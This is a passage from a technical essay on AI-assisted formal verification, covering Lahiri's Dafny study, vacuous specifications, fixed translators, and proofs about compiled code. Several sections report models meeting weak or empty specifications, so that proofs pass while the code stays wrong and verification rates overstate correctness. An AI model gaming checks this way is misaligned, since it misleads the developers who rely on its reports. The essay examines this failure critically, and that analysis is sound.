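Lahiri's dataset comes from HumanEval, a public collection of short Python exercises. The dataset contains 103 correct programs and a buggy version of each. GPT-4 wrote the postconditions from the exercises' descriptions, and earlier researchers scored them with tests. The median program has seven lines, the longest has 29, and 55% contain a loop.

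GPT-5.6-Sol, OpenAI's flagship model when Lahiri wrote the paper, translated the programs and searched for proofs. It could restart from stage 1 up to five times per program and had ten rounds to repair each proof.

| Method | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny, proving programs correct | 72 of 103 correct programs | 5 buggy programs | 94% |
| Dafny, proving programs wrong | 47 of 103 buggy programs | 6 correct programs | 89% |
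| Dafny, both combined | 118 of all 206 programs | 10 | 92% |
| CBMC, finding failing inputs | 65 of 103 buggy programs | 7 correct programs | 90% |

The combined pipeline tries to refute each program first and attempts a proof of correctness only if that fails. It resolved 57% of the programs correctly and abstained on 78. CBMC found 63% of the bugs, while Dafny found 46%. CBMC searches for a failing input itself, whereas the Dafny version depends on the model to guess one and then prove that it fails. Lahiri expects proof to scale better, because bounded search becomes harder as chains of function calls get deeper, but the programs here are short and don't test this.

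Two programs must have received both a proof and a refutation, because the separate Dafny runs issued 130 verdicts but the combined pipeline issued only 128. A sound verifier can't produce both for the same formal problem, so the model must have formalised those two programs differently in the two runs. Comparing the results could have flagged them for review.

Libraries caused the most difficulty. For exercises that import a module or use an unusual built-in function, Dafny proved 3 of 9 correct programs and refuted 1 of 9 buggy ones, with 4 wrong verdicts. Strings were also difficult. Among the correct programs that work with collections of data, Dafny proved 4 of the 10 that directly manipulate strings and 11 of the other 15.

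### Comparison with simpler methods

Lahiri also showed a model each Python program with its specification and asked whether the program satisfied it. This "judge" gave an answer in all 206 cases and was right in 72% of them. It rejected 56 of the 103 correct programs and accepted two of the 103 buggy ones.

The pipeline's 92% is higher than the 72% for Lahiri's judge because the pipeline abstained when it had no proof, while the judge always answered. The judge gave more right answers in total, 148 to the pipeline's 118. A judge that answered only when confident would be a closer comparison, though its users still wouldn't have a proof to inspect.

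Nagini, a conventional verifier that checks Python directly, did much worse. It rejected 83% of the programs because they had no type annotations, and it proved none of them. After an agent added annotations, 98% of the programs reached the verifier, but Nagini still proved only 2%. Lahiri attributes the result to missing preconditions and library specifications and the lack of automatic proof search, and doesn't treat it as a judgement of Nagini. The experiment doesn't show how well Nagini would do if an agent also wrote those specifications and searched for the proofs.

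The results depend heavily on the model. Each row below uses the same prompts, safeguards and limits.

| Model | Correct programs proved | Buggy programs proved | Buggy programs refuted | Correct programs refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72 | 5 | 47 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 56 | 38 | 34 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 7 | 0 |

GPT-5-mini proved 38 buggy programs correct despite the safeguards. The safeguards stop a model from changing the problem during proof search, but they can't make a weak model formalise it correctly. Lahiri concludes that only GPT-5.6-Sol is useful on this dataset. That seems too harsh on Sonnet as a bug finder. Of its 41 refutations, 39 were right, a higher share than GPT-5.6-Sol's, although three entries in that run never finished.

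### Where the wrong verdicts came from

Lahiri investigated all 11 wrong verdicts from the separate Dafny runs.

| Program | Wrong verdict | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| `string_xor` | Refuted | Strings of different lengths |
| `find_closest_elements` | Refuted | A NaN ("not a number") value in the list |
| `modp` | Refuted | A negative modulus |
| `vowels_count` | Refuted | The letter İ, which Python lowercases to an i and a separate dot |
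| `decimal_to_binary` | Refuted | A negative number |
| `histogram` | Refuted | Words of more than one letter |
| `parse_nested_parens` | Proved | A precondition that excluded empty text and extra spaces |
| `sum_squares` | Proved | An input type that allowed only whole numbers |
| `double_the_difference` | Proved | An input type that allowed only whole numbers |
| `max_element` | Proved | A faulty description of Python's `max` |
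| `sort_array` | Proved | A precondition that excluded negative numbers |

The six refutations involve missing preconditions. In `modp`, for example, the task is to compute 2ⁿ modulo p, and the postcondition requires the result to be at least 0 and less than p. The model's counterexample was p = −1, and no number is both at least 0 and less than −1. The description does not rule out negative p, but Lahiri assumes that the reference programs are correct and so counts the refutation as wrong.

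Running the Python wouldn't have removed any of these errors, because the assertion does fail on all six inputs. The disagreement is about which inputs count, as it was with many bug reports sent to curl. A developer might welcome the `modp` counterexample, since it shows that the assertion needs the condition p > 0.

A precondition that is too strong hides bugs. The buggy `parse_nested_parens` fails on text with a space at the end, but the model had assumed that such text never occurs. In two other programs, the model chose a list of whole numbers for the input, which hid bugs that appear only with floating-point numbers. In these three cases, a user who saw the assumption in plain English might have noticed the problem. Stage 5 should provide that plain-English version, but Lahiri hasn't evaluated this stage.

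The `max_element` error exposes a gap in goal-blind staging. The buggy program finds the largest number in a list and then adds 1. When the model described Python's built-in `max` for Dafny, it copied the program's loop, including the extra 1, so the program matched its specification. The model had access to the program when it wrote this description, although the goal was hidden. Testing the description on the list [3] would have exposed the mistake, because the copied function returns 4 and Python's `max` returns 3. Lahiri's tool doesn't test its library descriptions in this way.

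The last case, `sort_array`, is an error in the dataset. The exercise specifies non-negative numbers and the program fails only on negative ones, so the proof was reasonable.

### Using a fixed translator

A conventional program can also do the translation. *PastaLean* (Gupta, Markopoulos and Gadgil, 2026) translates Python into Lean with fixed rules, because a language model might turn incorrect Python into correct Lean. It translates more than 92% of the reference programs in an extended version of HumanEval, and the translations pass all of that benchmark's numerical tests. Developers or models write the specifications in Python, and the same rules translate them into Lean.

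Fixed rules always treat the same code in the same way, so people can inspect them once and correct any errors for every later program. Gupta and colleagues also argue that an error in the rules is very unlikely to turn an incorrect program into a correct one. That is plausible for random mistakes, but some of their simplifications could do this. In Python, if `a` is a list, then after `b = a` both names refer to that list, so a change to `b` also changes `a`. By default, PastaLean treats them as separate copies, which could remove a bug caused by accidentally changing the shared list, though an optional mode models the sharing. The version used for proofs also replaces floating-point numbers with exact real numbers, which would hide the rounding problem in `shifted_mean`.

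Fixed translators also contain ordinary bugs. In *A Trust Ledger and an Execution Check*, Singavarapu and Bhatt (2026) report that their translator from C to Lean treated the character `'x'` as a string, so a loop that counted occurrences of x returned 0 for every input. The translator had reported no gaps in this code, and they found the error only by running the translation. They recommend reporting the code a translator rejects separately from the code it attempts, then running the translations against the original language to find silent errors.

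*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives figures for both approaches on COBOL, an old language still common in banking. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 94 programs from outside sources into Python and failed on 57% of them, but this includes translations that the checker couldn't verify, so the share with real errors is probably lower. Ironproof, the company's own tool, translates with fixed rules and checks the result with Z3. Z3 compares the Python with the tool's own interpretation of the COBOL, so it can miss a mistake in that interpretation. Blain ran 49 of the outside programs whose translations an earlier version of the tool had proved equivalent, and 24 gave different results from a real COBOL system.

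A fixed translator would not have prevented most of the wrong verdicts in Lahiri's study. Nine of the 11 errors concern missing or overly strong preconditions or the choice of input type, and PastaLean's users would still have to supply the preconditions. PastaLean might have prevented the `max_element` error because its library contains a fixed definition of `max`.

### How far the results reach

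Lahiri wants a tool that separates correct programs from incorrect ones with an accuracy of, say, 99.99%, which would mean one wrong verdict in 10,000. The combined pipeline was wrong in 10 of 128 verdicts, or about one in 13.

The study reports a single run on a small set of programs. Given sampling error alone, the true precision could be anywhere from roughly 86% to 96%, and another run could produce different translations. The test is also too small to confirm the target. Even a tool that made no mistakes would need about 30,000 independent verdicts to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below one in 10,000.

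The choice of programs probably made the task easier than it would be in practice. HumanEval has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen the exercises and their solutions in training. Lahiri also removed six exercises after extra tests showed that the correct program violated its specification. Developers with a faulty specification would get more refutations like the one for `modp`. Half of the test programs were buggy, and precision would change with a different proportion.

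Nearly all the errors here came from library descriptions and preconditions, and larger programs would rely on many more of both. Lahiri calls for datasets that include concurrency and richer libraries, and for tests of the translations and specifications.

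## What a finished proof still leaves to be trusted

In the five cases where Lahiri's method proved a buggy program correct, the proofs were valid but the formal problem did not include the bug. Even without a translation step, a proof can establish something other than what was intended. In many newer systems, a model writes the program, its specification and its proof from a request in English, and weaker specifications are easier to meet.

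Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, separate three questions that people tend to merge when they call code "verified":

1. Did the verifier accept the proof?
2. Does the proof refer to the specification?
3. Does the specification capture the requirement?

A verifier answers only the first.

### The largest number in a list

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate the questions with a request for the largest number in a list. The Dafny below is a version of their example. The specification is a *predicate*, a named condition that is either true or false:

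```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall x :: x in nums ==> x <= r
}
```

The result r must appear in the list, and no element may exceed it. This method ignores the list altogether:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
{
  r := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the method because it has no `ensures` line, so Dafny has nothing to prove about r. `MaxCorrect` is unused in another file. The answer to the first question is yes, and to the second, no.

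If the developer adds `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)`, Dafny rejects the method. But a model that also writes the specification might have defined the predicate like this:

```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}
```

Dafny now accepts the method again. For the list [5, 3, 7] the method returns 0, which meets the specification because 0 ≥ 0. The proof shows only that the method meets its specification, which has little to do with the largest number. The specification even rules out some right answers, such as −2 for the list [−4, −2]. A reader who sees only `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)` would have no reason to suspect this.

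Vempaty and colleagues answer the second question with an automatic check. Let E₁, …, Eₙ be a method's postconditions, Ids(Eᵢ) the names that appear in Eᵢ, and Preds(S) the predicates and functions that the specification S defines. The method passes if

n ≥ 1 ∧ ∃i ∃p ∈ Preds(S) : p ∈ Ids(Eᵢ)

In words, the method has at least one postcondition, and at least one postcondition mentions something from the specification. The check reads only the text of the program, so it takes less than 10 milliseconds. It also makes mistakes in both directions:

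| Postcondition of `Max` | Method body | Dafny | Passes the check? | Captures the requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Returns 0 | Accepts | No | No |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined as r ≥ 0 | Returns 0 | Accepts | Yes | No |
| The full condition, written out in the method | A correct loop | Accepts | No | Yes |
| `MaxCorrect`, defined in full | A correct loop | Accepts | Yes | Yes |

The third row has a valid proof and fails the check only because the programmer wrote the condition in the method instead of using the predicate's name.

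### What a 99.1% acceptance rate measured

Vempaty and colleagues applied the check to a method that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula published in 2025, in which a model solves a programming exercise in Dafny and a compiler translates the solution into Python. They rebuilt the method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every exercise in three public collections.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
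|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Share of accepted programs that pass the check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, about 31 of the 1,625 accepted programs (2%) had a proof that referred to the specification. In another 3.4%, the method had a postcondition that mentioned no predicate from the specification, though any of these could be as good as the third row of the table above. The remaining 94.7% had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny still proved some useful things, such as that the program eventually stops, but nothing general about the answer.

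The prompt probably explains much of this. The example that Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula gave the model has no postcondition and puts the expected results in statements such as `expect r == 7`. Dafny assumes that an `expect` statement is true during verification and tests it only when the program runs. Opus followed the example's pattern. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of summarising such a system with one number, not the system itself. They did not try another prompt, so they can't separate the prompt's effect from the model's own tendencies.

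Most of the 1,640 attempts were right anyway, with 1,519 passing HumanEval's own tests and 1,270 passing a harder set. But Dafny accepted 1,625 of them (99.1%), so at least 355 accepted programs, more than one in five, failed the harder tests. The verification rate therefore substantially overstates how many programs were correct.

Programs with a postcondition passed HumanEval's tests less often than programs without one (80.2% versus 94.2%). Only 86 programs had a postcondition, and the model may have written postconditions mainly for harder exercises, so this isn't evidence that writing them does harm.

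Vempaty and colleagues' own system, VCG, checks that the answer to the second question is yes. One agent writes the specification, another writes the program, and a third works on the proof until Dafny accepts it and the check passes. An internal audit found that about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted before the check was added failed it.

Vempaty and colleagues then tested VCG on two sets of exercises in Rust, counting a program as fully verified only if every component had a proof that passed the check. In one set, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and in the other, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. A weak specification is an obvious possible cause, but a failure could also come from the compiler that turns Dafny into Rust, from the code that connects the program to the tests, or from a test with the wrong expected answer. The researchers did not sort the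 failures by cause, so the two percentages are upper limits on the share of these programs that failed because of their specifications.

### Testing the specification itself

A developer can test a specification much as they would test a program. Post2Exe, a check from the VeriContest benchmark, turns a postcondition into code that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. It then runs this code on known correct outputs, which the postcondition should accept, and known incorrect ones, which it should reject.

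Research on nl2postcond, the task of turning natural language into postconditions, uses a related measure, which counts how many buggy variants of a program a postcondition rejects. Suppose four buggy versions of `Max` receive the list [5, 3, 7]. One returns 0, one the first element (5), one the smallest (3), and one the largest plus 1 (8).

| Postcondition | Accepts the right answer, 7? | Buggy versions rejected |
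|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0 | Yes | 0 of 4 |
| r is in the list | Yes | 2 of 4 |
| r is at least as large as every element | Yes | 3 of 4 |
| r is larger than every element | No | 3 of 4 |
| r is in the list and at least as large as every element | Yes | 4 of 4 |

The test needs both correct and incorrect outputs. The fourth postcondition rejects as many bugs as the third, but a program could satisfy it on this list only by returning a wrong answer. The score also depends on which bugs the tester chooses. Without the version that returns 8, the third postcondition would have a perfect score. The postcondition r ≥ 0 accepts the right answer here only because the list has no negative numbers.

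Vempaty and colleagues ran Post2Exe on the 1,316 VCG programs from the second Rust set that had complete proofs and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) passed all of VeriContest's checks, which also cover the precondition. Since Dafny had accepted all the proofs and the code had passed its tests, most of the other 59.3% probably failed because their preconditions or postconditions were inadequate.

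Tests of the program can't reveal that the specification is too weak, because the program is correct. But if a developer later rewrites the program and introduces a bug, the verifier may accept the new version too, since the specification allows both.

An impossible assumption can also empty a statement of meaning. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, an article from the verification company Runtime Verification, give an example from Cornish and colleagues' *FaithformBench*. The exercise contains a deliberate mistake: "if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51". The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. A model trained to translate mathematics into Lean produced a statement equivalent to

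∀x ∈ ℕ (3ˣ = 5 → 3ˣ⁺² = 51)

which is true. The model had quietly made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the claim after the arrow never has to hold. If x can be any real number, it is about 1.46 and the statement is false, as it should be.

Lahiri's check for contradictory assumptions would catch the impossible x, but not the postcondition r ≥ 0, which contradicts nothing.

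Cornish and colleagues found such silent corrections in every specially trained translator they tested. The problem was worst in the translators that did best on correct statements. Tolmach and Klaus also cite a study in which 89.5% of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful. Asking another model to review the specification helps only partly. In a study of Verus, a verifier for Rust, language model judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications.

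### Proofs about compiled code

A specification is easier to trust if it is short and was written before the search for a proof began. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project on 123 open-source libraries in which Anthropic and the company Theorem used such specifications.

All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by *fuzzing*, or running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. A fuzz test needs an entry point, a short piece of code that passes each input to the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved a property of 239 of these entry points.

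The property extends what the fuzz test already checked. If P is the compiled program and X is the set of inputs that the fuzzer has tried, a clean fuzzing run establishes that

∀x ∈ X : P exits normally on x

The proof replaces X with the set of all inputs under 64 MB. "Exits normally" rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Fuzzing could not cover so many inputs. There are 2⁸⁰ possible inputs of just ten bytes, and a fuzzer trying a million per second would need about 38 billion years to try them all.

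The tests already existed, so the goal was largely fixed before Claude began looking for a proof. This left little room for the agent tricks that produced Lahiri's false proofs. The same property applies to an XML parser and an image decoder, so a reviewer doesn't need a new definition of success for each library.

But the property covers only a small part of what users want. An XML parser that discarded its input and exited would satisfy it, as would a program that printed a negative midpoint after an overflow. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude proved more for one piece of software, showing that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format.

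### Why the proofs start from machine code

Each proof is about the compiled RISC-V machine code itself, not the source code that people wrote, so it needs no translation like the one in Lahiri's method.

A proof about the binary file also removes the need to trust the compiler, because the proof must account for any bug the compiler introduces into the file. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two further reasons to verify binaries. A model of a processor can be smaller than a full model of a source language, and the same model works for programs from many compilers and languages, including hand-written machine code.

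A compiled file can also include supporting code that proofs about source code usually assume is correct. A post on kirancodes.me describes an attempt to break lean-zip, a verified Lean version of zlib. The post's author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up because it believed the code had no bugs. Overnight, Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel on six parts of the library. The experiment exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the code that compiled Lean programs rely on while they run.

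The theorems about lean-zip are still true, because they describe functions in Lean's logic, which doesn't include the runtime. A proof that the whole compiled program never makes a memory error would also have had to cover the runtime, and it would have failed at the overflow.

The drawback is that the proofs become very long. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a file with 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. The whole project produced around 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them, because Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, checks every step. Anthropic said the work took a few weeks, whereas formal verification has historically taken experts years.

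### What the 239 proofs assume

The guarantee depends on the conditions in the left column of this table. The right column gives examples of failures the guarantee would not cover.

| Condition | A failure that the proof doesn't rule out |
|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB | A crash that needs a larger file |
| The program enters the library through the tested entry point | A crash in a function that the entry point never calls |
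| The program has one thread | Two threads changing the same data at once |
| All library code is inside the compiled file | A fault in a shared library that the program loads when it starts |
| The program has a fixed memory budget | A crash on a device with a different amount of memory |
| The processor and Linux behave as the models describe | A hardware fault, or an error in the models |

These limits can exclude the bugs that are hardest to find. The overflow in Bloch's binary search, for example, occurs only in arrays far larger than most programs would build from a 64 MB input.

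The proof also applies to only one compiled file. If a distributor recompiles the source with another compiler, or for an ordinary PC, the new file has no proof. Most PCs and servers use x86 processors, not RISC-V, and Leip calls x86 notably harder to model. In October 2026, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published what they believe is the first machine-checked proof about the complete execution of a Linux program on 64-bit x86, including the standard C library.

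Claude patched the bugs it found, so some of the proofs for the 123 libraries presumably apply only to the repaired versions, and the figure doesn't mean that everything in the libraries' fuzz tests passed. Anthropic is publishing the specifications of targets that Claude couldn't prove, along with proofs for targets that needed no changes, and has invited others to check the work.

Every proof relies on the model of the processor, and that model can be wrong. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents helped to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of its compiled kernel. The proofs rest on a widely used formal description of RISC-V, written in the language Sail. The work uncovered a bug in that description and another in the tool that converts Sail descriptions to Lean. A proof that relied on the faulty part of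 the RISC-V description would have been about a processor that behaves differently from a real one.

The xv6 proofs also show how much a phrase like "the kernel is verified" can leave out. They cover *safety*, which here means that the kernel doesn't crash and that a few small programs run correctly on it. They don't cover progress, so a process could wait forever. They also don't rule out leaks of information from one process to another, though many people would expect a secure operating system to prevent them.

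Stronger properties need longer specifications, so people have more to read. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that proved security properties of libsignal, the code behind the Signal messaging app. The properties include authentication and forward secrecy, which means that stealing current keys doesn't expose past messages. Like Anthropic, the researchers worked on machine code, in this case for 64-bit ARM (AArch64).

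Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that nobody has proved correct. This greatly reduces what people must trust, to about one line for every 250 lines of machine-checked proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot of dense logic to review. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a small test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole of libsignal.

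### Finding bugs and ruling them out

While working on its proofs, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. One was a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat (CVE-2026-56132). The xv6 project found 11 bugs in the operating system. A proof has to account for every input, including the rare one that triggers a bug and that a fuzzer could run for years without generating.

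Formalising code can reveal bugs even if the proof is unfinished or the formal model is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the code of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. It used Lean and sometimes TLA+, a language for describing systems in which several things happen at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are errors that appear only when events happen in a certain order.

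Nothing in this process guarantees that the Lean and TLA+ models match the toolkit's code, but they don't have to match it to be useful for finding bugs. Suppose that in a model of a message queue, a message disappears if the connection closes after the message leaves the queue but before it arrives. A developer can write a test that closes the real connection at that moment. If the message disappears in the test, the bug is real, even if the model is wrong about other things.

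Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, applies the distinction between existential and universal claims to testing and verification. One mistake in a definition can undermine a proof, but not a failure that a developer has reproduced. The same error in a formal model therefore has different consequences in the two cases:

| Error in the formal model | When someone is looking for bugs | When someone wants to prove there are none |
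|---|---|---|
| It includes behaviour that the code lacks | A false alarm, which a test of the real code can expose | The proof may fail although the code is right |
| It leaves out behaviour that the code has | A missed bug | The proof may succeed although the code is wrong |

The case in the bottom right cell is the dangerous one, because the user gets a valid proof and no warning. The cases in the top row mostly waste time. Race conditions are a partial exception, since they can be so hard to reproduce that a developer might dismiss a real one as a false alarm.

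### How often a model-written model matches the code

Language models do leave things out, and misreading the code is only one cause. Tolmach and Klaus cite SysMoBench, a benchmark that asks models to describe real systems in TLA+. One task was to describe how the etcd database implements Raft, a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. Claude's answer was essentially the specification in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code.

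Another mistake was that the TLA+ model stored votes in a different data structure from ZooKeeper, a service for coordinating groups of computers. During an election between servers, ZooKeeper keeps the votes it has received in a map, so a server's new vote replaces its old one. The model kept them in a set. If server A votes for B and then switches to C, the map contains only the vote for C, while the set contains both votes. A theorem about elections might therefore hold in the model but not in ZooKeeper, or the reverse.

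The leading models' TLA+ descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax but only about 46% on agreement with the real code. That makes them a poor basis for a guarantee, but they may still be good enough for finding bugs if someone tests each suspected bug.

People, too, can leave gaps between a formal model and the code. Category Labs has been verifying parts of Monad, a blockchain, since early 2025. Its *finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses Monad's reserve balance feature as a case study. Verification caught problems in the feature's design, but it could miss others because the implementation diverged from the proved model.

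*Differential fuzzing* can reveal differences between a formal model and the real program, but it can't prove that there are none. A tester compiles the model into a program, runs it and the real program on the same generated inputs, and looks for differences. Anthropic used a similar comparison for another part of its project, an interpreter for a subset of Python. The interpreter is proven to follow a formal account of how CPython, the standard Python implementation, behaves. Because the proof doesn't cover CPython itself, the team also ran the interpreter and CPython on more than 1.7 million random programs.

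The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on roughly 850 programs. OpenNET reports that the differences were all known edge cases. This is good evidence for the kinds of program the generator produced, but the link between the proof and CPython still rests on testing.

### Optimism about proofs, doubts about statements

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI will make formal verification mainstream. If a model can prove that its code is correct, he would prefer the proof to human review. He considers proof writing one of the best uses for a language model, because a checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again.

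A year later, the part of this prediction about proofs looks right. Agents have written millions of lines of proof about software that people use every day. The checkers are getting better too. De Moura told Lorica that two of Lean's independent checkers now have their own correctness proofs, and that a third will soon.

Kleppmann's argument is much weaker as a reason to stop reviewing code. A checker rejects invalid proofs, but the `Max` method that always returns 0 has a valid proof that it meets its specification. Somebody still has to look at the specification, the code or a test result to learn that the method is wrong.

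Tolmach and Klaus, whose company uses AI to write proofs, are enthusiastic about the method as a way to find bugs. They think the difficult part has moved from the proof to the choice of what to prove. Before a prover can start on a queue that several threads share, a developer has to decide whether to prove memory safety, the order in which items come out, or the absence of locks that could make a thread wait. The developer must also decide whether memory can run out and which operations happen in a single step.

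The seL4 operating system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, has a full proof of correctness. Experts spent years on its specification. An agent can now produce a specification in minutes, but that saves time only if somebody can confirm that it is the right one.

Keles worries about the volume of software now claimed to be verified. When only a few specialists did this work, their reputations backed claims such as "seL4 is a verified kernel". Other experts reviewed the theorems and people built further systems on top of them, yet some verified systems still turned out to have bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software in the world tenfold and the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold. Reviewers could not keep up with an increase anywhere close to that.

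He also doubts that every part of a program can be verified. A database has a fairly clear definition of correct behaviour, but a user interface has guidelines, user demands and questions of taste. A developer can prove some facts about the interface, but not that it is right.

Keles still calls himself very optimistic about formal verification. He mainly wants people to stop saying "formally verified software" and to name the property, the object and the assumptions each time. For Anthropic's project, "Claude verified 123 libraries" would become something like "239 test programs built on these libraries exit without crashing on any input under 64 MB, on a single-threaded model of RISC-V and Linux with a fixed amount of memory". A developer can compare the longer statement with the way a product actually uses one of the libraries.

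## Deciding how much checking an answer needs

Even when a guarantee is precisely worded, a developer has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. That depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do.

Let p be the probability that an answer is right, B the benefit of acting on a right answer, and L the loss from acting on a wrong one, both compared with not acting. Acting pays on average when

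pB > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B)

Suppose a language model suggests which function is causing a crash. Following the hint saves the programmer 20 minutes if it is right and wastes 5 if it is wrong. The hint is worth following if its chance of being right is above 5/25, or 20%, even if it is probably wrong.

Merging a patch without review requires much more confidence. If skipping the review saves 30 minutes and a bad patch takes 50 hours to repair, the confidence threshold is 3,000/3,030, or about 99%. If the patch handles payments and a mistake would take 500 hours to repair, the threshold is 99.9%. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of repair time to time saved.

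*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule that OpenAI uses to decide which comments its AI code reviewer should show. This rule also subtracts the time a person spends checking the comment. If checking takes time V, the threshold becomes (L + V)/(L + B). For the crash hint, 2 minutes of checking would raise the threshold from 20% to 28%.

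### Why one precision figure is not enough

The rule depends on the probability that a particular verdict is right, which can differ greatly from a tool's overall score. On the 206 Python programs Lahiri tested, the Dafny pipeline scored 92% overall and the language model judge scored 72%, but the results for each type of verdict are less clear about whether the pipeline is the safer choice for every purpose.

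| Verdict | Right in the experiment (half the programs buggy) | Share right if 5% of programs are buggy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "correct" | 47 of 49 (96%) | 99.8% |
| Dafny proves the program correct | 72 of 77 (94%) | 99.6% |
| Judge says "buggy" | 101 of 157 (64%) | 9% |
| Dafny proves the program wrong | 47 of 53 (89%) | 29% |

The last column adjusts for the fact that most code a team receives is not half buggy. Let b be the share of programs with bugs, s the share of correct programs that a tool calls correct, and f the share of buggy programs that it calls correct. A "correct" verdict is then right with probability

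(1 − b)s / ((1 − b)s + bf)

For the judge, s is 47/103 and f is 2/103, so at a bug rate of b = 0.05, a program it accepts has a 99.8% chance of being correct. Much of this comes from the low bug rate, since a developer who accepted every program unread would be right 95% of the time.

A low bug rate makes "buggy" verdicts less reliable. If 50 of 1,000 programs were buggy, the judge would flag about 49 of those 50 and 517 of the 950 correct programs. Dafny would refute 23 buggy programs and 55 correct ones. A developer could reasonably trust the judge's approval of a program like these but not its rejection.

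The judge's "correct" verdicts were right slightly more often than Dafny's, but the difference comes from only two mistakes against five. Given sampling error, the judge's true rate of accepting buggy programs could be as high as about 7%, and Dafny's about 11%. At those rates, a "correct" verdict from either would be right about 99.2% of the time. We therefore can't tell from this experiment which is safer, and neither result meets the 99.9% threshold for the payments patch. The programs were also short exercises, so the figures may not hold for patches to a large codebase. Dafny proved 70% of the correct programs, while the judge accepted 46%.

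The percentages also don't reflect that other people can inspect and rerun the pipeline's proof, while the judge provides only an opinion. If a reader caught the three false proofs that relied on too narrow a precondition or input type, and rejected no good proofs, the 99.6% would rise to about 99.9%.

Newer results for AI reviewers are much better, and they show that wrong labels in the test data can distort such comparisons. Farrag (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, on short Python and Java programs in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* The models rejected 10.6% of the programs labelled correct. Farrag then searched for counterexamples and found that many of the rejected programs were wrong, often because of faults such as integer overflow in the Java versions. With corrected labels, the models rejected 3.7% of the correct programs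 and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones.

At a 5% bug rate, those figures would make a "buggy" verdict right about 58% of the time and a "correct" verdict right more than 99.9% of the time. Farrag searched hardest among the programs that the models had rejected, which probably makes the models look more accurate than they are. Lahiri's judge also had to decide whether a program satisfied a formal assertion, while Farrag's models compared it with a written requirement, so the difference between 9% and 58% doesn't measure progress. Some of the 56 rejections counted as false for Lahiri's judge may also have been justified, since all six of Dafny's "wrong" refutations were real counterexamples to the assertions as written.

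### What each kind of evidence rules out

If the available answer falls short of the threshold, a developer can look for stronger evidence. The table compares the kinds discussed so far.

| Evidence | What it rules out | What stays trusted | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's opinion | Nothing for certain | The model's whole judgement | One answer |
| Agreement among several samples | Some mistakes that vary from run to run | That the samples don't share a mistake | Several answers |
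| Structured reasoning | Nothing for certain, though gaps are easier to see | Every step that nobody checks | About three times the steps of an ordinary answer in one test |
| A running witness | The claim that this failure can't happen in the program that ran | That the input and any invented code are realistic | A build, a run and often several attempts |
| A checked argument | Conclusions that don't follow from the stated facts | That the facts are true of the code, unless a tool checks them too | A translation into logic and a solver run |
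| A proof about a translation | Any violation in the translated program, for inputs that the precondition allows | The translation, library descriptions, precondition and specification | Repeated translations and proof attempts |
| A proof about compiled code | Any violation in that file, within the stated limits | The specification and the models of the processor and operating system | Weeks of agent work for a large project |

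The last four rows also require trust in the compiler, solver or proof checker used. The right evidence depends on the claim, so not every question needs the evidence in every row.

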